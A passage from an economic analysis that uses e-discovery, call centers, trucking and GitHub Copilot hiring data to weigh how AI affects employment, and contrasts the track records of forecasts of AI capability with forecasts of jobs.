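Digital photography differed from e-discovery software at nearly every step of the formula. Processing film was most of the job for photo lab workers, and digital cameras removed the need for it. Consumers adopted the cameras quickly and did not need approval from a court or an employer. Higher demand for photographs could not preserve the jobs, because digital pictures needed no developing.

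Trucking is a case where adoption stayed near zero. During the 2010s, many people expected self-driving trucks to threaten drivers' jobs. The Bureau made no adjustment for them, reasoning that safety and regulation would delay the technology, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. The Bureau made the right choice for that period. But the growth can't be used to predict what will happen once trucks drive themselves on ordinary routes, because too few self-driving trucks were in use to affect employment.

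Call center workers are a better comparison for language models, because most of their job is answering customers' questions and chatbots are already in use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone." Sellers (2026) contrasts this forecast with continued growth in the Philippines in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

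The number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. The number was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters but in no other quarter since 2009, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

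Other reports seem to contradict this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites the Philippine industry association, whose contact center and business process companies added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes fast growth overseas.

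Both can be true. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, so companies may have moved some jobs to the Philippines while employing fewer people worldwide. The Philippine total also includes office jobs that don't involve answering calls. Someone who looked only at Manila would conclude that AI had not reduced employment, but might blame AI for losses at an American call center whose jobs had moved to Manila. The same confusion arose when document review moved from associates to contract reviewers.

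Revelio Labs also has a plausible comparison group, which studies of e-discovery lacked. In middle-income countries, call center employment rose and fell with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, employment in the other jobs has kept growing, while call center employment has stalled or shrunk. A general slowdown can't easily explain the divergence, although American proposals to discourage offshoring might explain part of it.

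A fall of 5.3 percent is nowhere near "totally gone," but it is about what modest use of current tools would produce. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, which means 13 percent less time for each. If that applied to the whole job, 40 percent of workers used such a tool and the number of problems stayed the same, employment would fall by

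0.13 × 0.40 = 0.052,

or 5.2 percent. Other combinations give the same answer, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. It does show that a real effect of AI can be small at first even in an occupation where software can help with nearly everything.

### Displacement that headcounts miss

Most of the evidence on e-discovery consists of employment totals. A study of programmers shows how much such totals can leave out. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026), Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational companies as they adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that helps write code.

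Companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest, and the early adopters in this group had already been hiring faster. To avoid this bias, Raymond and Dillon used the dates on which companies reviewed their existing contracts with GitHub. Those dates were fixed before Copilot went on sale, and a review was a convenient time to buy it. A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, for reasons unrelated to hiring plans.

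At companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, adoption reduced technical hiring by an estimated 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, and hiring of experienced ones did not change. The companies did not dismiss more people, and their total technical staff stayed about the same size. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is 64 a year, less than 1 percent of the average company's 8,000 employees.

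A headcount would have missed a large drop in opportunities for beginners. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting the whole American labor market in the same way, by slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. But a simple before-and-after comparison of hiring would have exaggerated Copilot's effect, because hiring also fell by a third, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff a month, at companies that never bought it.

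Slow hiring could also have hidden displacement by e-discovery software for a few years. It probably didn't hide much at large law firms, whose graduate hiring nearly doubled between the classes of 2011 and 2024. We don't know whether it hid displacement among contract reviewers, because nobody counted their jobs or their hiring.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of jobs

Forecasts about what AI can do have a record almost the reverse of those about law. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

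Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones, but he expected AI to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though fully validating the result could take several years.

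Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress toward superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to roughly 75 percent. They could calculate this because the scenario gave numbers and dates, as few of the legal forecasts did.

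The two records are compatible because they concern different parts of the formula. A forecast of capability is mainly about how much time a tool could save and on which tasks. A forecast of jobs must also account for adoption and growth in the amount of work, and a mistake about either can make it wrong even when the forecast of the technology is right. Markoff's 2011 article contained both kinds. Tom Mitchell's prediction that computers would soon understand a good deal of language was right, while Lynch's prediction about the size of the legal sector has so far been wrong.

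Todd notes that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on employment by now, and that there have been none. His figures on use help explain this. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. If those tasks took an average amount of time and AI cut it by 23 percent, the high end of the workplace results, the saving was

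0.057 × 0.23 = 0.013,

or 1.3 percent of working hours. Adoption was faster than expected and still far too low to show up in national employment figures.

It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a forecast of AI's abilities because the lawyers of 2011 kept their jobs, or to assume that job losses will come early because AI's mathematical ability did. Remus and Levy underestimated software that writes legal arguments and overestimated how much lawyers' hours would fall by 2020.

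### How good a guide e-discovery is

The case for using e-discovery as a guide is that much about legal work has stayed the same. Lawyers who use language models deal with the same courts and clients as those who used predictive coding, most firms still bill by the hour, and a lawyer is still responsible for the result. The earlier forecasters saw software do one part of a job and predicted that it would replace the whole job. Many of them also sold the software. Forecasters still commonly do both, and e-discovery gives readers good reason to ask what share of lawyers' tasks the software can do, and how widely it has been adopted, before believing any prediction about lawyers.

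On modest assumptions, growth in legal work could also offset the hours that language models save. In the earlier illustration, the models saved 6.7 percent of lawyers' hours. Legal work would have to grow by 7.2 percent to offset this, or 1.4 percent a year over five years. Large firms' billable hours grew by more than 1.4 percent in 2025.

The case against starts from the same formula, which implies that clients needed to buy only 3.6 percent more work to keep lawyers fully employed. E-discovery software was therefore never a serious test of the demand response. Associates who no longer read documents could also spend the time on research and drafting, which are now among the tasks that language models do best. And predictive coding remained a tool for sorting documents, whereas the range of tasks that language models can do keeps growing, so both the task share and the time saved can rise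 from year to year.

Lawyers may adopt language models faster than they adopted predictive coding, because language models avoid the training costs that made predictive coding too expensive for many smaller cases.

E-discovery is a reasonable guide to the next few years if language models save less than about 10 percent of lawyers' hours, since ordinary growth in legal work can offset that. It is a poor guide if they save 40 percent, because work would have to grow by two-thirds to offset the savings, and the outcome would depend mostly on how quickly lawyers adopted the tools. If adoption took twenty years, work would have to grow by 2.6 percent a year, which is slower than large firms managed before 2008, but if it took five, work would have to grow at about twice that pre-2008 rate.

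The contract reviewers are a closer precedent for savings that large, because software could take over most of their work. Payroll records showing that their total hours did not fall after 2012 because clients had more documents reviewed would be evidence that demand can grow enough to offset a large saving in labor. Most of the reassuring figures about lawyers would be irrelevant if the records showed that reviewers' hours collapsed.
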